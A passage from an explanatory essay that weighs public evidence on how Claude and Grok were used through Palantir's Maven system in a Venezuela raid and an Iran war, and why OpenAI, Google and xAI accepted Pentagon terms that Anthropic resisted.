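The public record links Claude to the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and both Claude and Grok to the war in Iran. The evidence is weakest for Claude's use in the raid. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* relays press reports that the military used Claude through some Palantir system. Claude may have translated messages, summarized reports or helped with the plan, but nobody who knows has said publicly which.

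More is publicly known about Iran, because the military ran much of its targeting there through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's successor to the tool that Google had helped build. Maven combines several kinds of software. Computer-vision models, which are not chatbots, search drone and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An officer can then use the same program to compare the aircraft or missiles in range by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result.

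Language models such as Claude help people interpret this information. An analyst can ask a question in ordinary English and get an answer drawn from many sources. According to a former Maven official cited by CSIS, a language model can also look for patterns in thousands of detections, help interpret what an enemy intends and suggest possible responses. It can therefore influence which targets a commander chooses to hit without finding the targets or firing weapons itself.

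These systems save a lot of labor. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That is one person's estimate, and it is unclear what the official was measuring.

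CSIS says that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and that Claude had supplied Maven's language features until then. The government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, according to L'Orient Today. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude.

The official figure of 2,000 targets comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued xAI for running gas turbines without permits at the site that powers its data centers. On June 15 the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened national security. The government attached a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO.

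The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes Stanley's sworn statement that the military relies on a "Grok Gov Model". The department says that Grok, working through Maven, enabled American forces to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Stanley said this showed how much more efficient the Grok model had made military operations.

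According to the Justice Department and Common Dreams, Stanley credited Grok with enabling the strikes. L'Orient Today and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* instead quote him as crediting Maven and saying Grok made it more efficient. Grok's role is much smaller in the second version, because Maven had been used to find targets for years without it.

There are other reasons to be cautious about crediting Grok. The government was trying to keep xAI's power on, so it had an incentive to present Grok as indispensable. It is also unclear from the quoted passages which 96 hours Stanley meant. If he meant the start of the war, Grok would have had to be working in Maven when, by CSIS's account, Claude supplied Maven's language features. Michael has also said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not easily switch on other models.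 The Pentagon may have added Grok later in the war, or used the two models for different tasks.

The rate of strikes also doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets. Military planners may have chosen many of them months before the war. If they instead picked all 2,000 during those four days, a cell with 20 people always on duty would have had just under one person-hour per target. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how many targets were new.

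Stanley's statement, as the government quotes it, and CSIS's account don't discuss individual strikes, so they can't show whether a model contributed to any of them, including the one on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. A missile may hit a school because of an old map, a mislabeled image, a false statement in a model's summary or a commander's decision, or because it missed its target. To find out whether a model contributed, investigators would need records of what it was asked, what it answered and who read the answer. The Pentagon controls those records, and Warren asked how it validates AI targeting information to try to learn whether anyone checks those records.

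### Why the other labs accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI may have wanted limits like Anthropic's but given them up to avoid losing the work. Or they may have believed that the law, rather than the companies that supply the military, should decide what the military does with AI.

That belief is common, even among people who distrust the labs. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". OpenAI wrote that the only good path requires "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". The six senators accepted the principle but still sided with Anthropic. They wanted elected officials to set the rules and did not think Congress had done so yet.

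OpenAI's conduct fits honest disagreement fairly well. By its own account, it rejected the "minimal refusal rates" clause, and it then obtained a surveillance clause that the law did not require. It also told the government that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk and asked officials to settle with Anthropic and offer every lab the same terms, which a company that only wanted Anthropic's business would be unlikely to do.

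Competition probably explains the timing of OpenAI's agreement better than its terms. OpenAI wrote that it had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready, then agreed to that work on the day the Pentagon expelled the lab that had been doing it. OpenAI said it had been working hard on the safeguards, and there is no evidence that it skipped a test, but it seems unlikely that they happened to be ready that evening by coincidence.

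xAI had agreed to classified use in February, before Anthropic's deadline, and there is no public sign that it asked for limits that competition could have weakened. Google's history looks more like a gradual loosening of limits than OpenAI's does, but the loosening began well before this dispute. Google had given up its pledge on weapons and surveillance a year before the Pentagon made its demand.

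Pentagon officials used competition to weaken Anthropic's position. Michael said he sought out several suppliers after the trouble with one. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Stanley reasoned about foreign rivals much as a lab manager might about domestic ones. Graham reported that, when asked about calls to slow AI development, Stanley said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

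The labs had more power to resist than this suggests. Stanley said under oath in June that Grok was one of only three advanced models suitable for critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks. If the makers of the other two had insisted on Anthropic's two clauses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the clauses or depend on xAI alone. Michael had already called it irresponsible to rely on one company.

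Warren asked Hegseth for every change that either side had proposed in the negotiations, and those drafts would show whether OpenAI or Google ever sought stricter limits. If OpenAI's first draft flatly banned autonomous weapons, that would suggest the company gave up a limit it wanted, whereas a first draft that already deferred to the law would suggest it disagreed with Anthropic.
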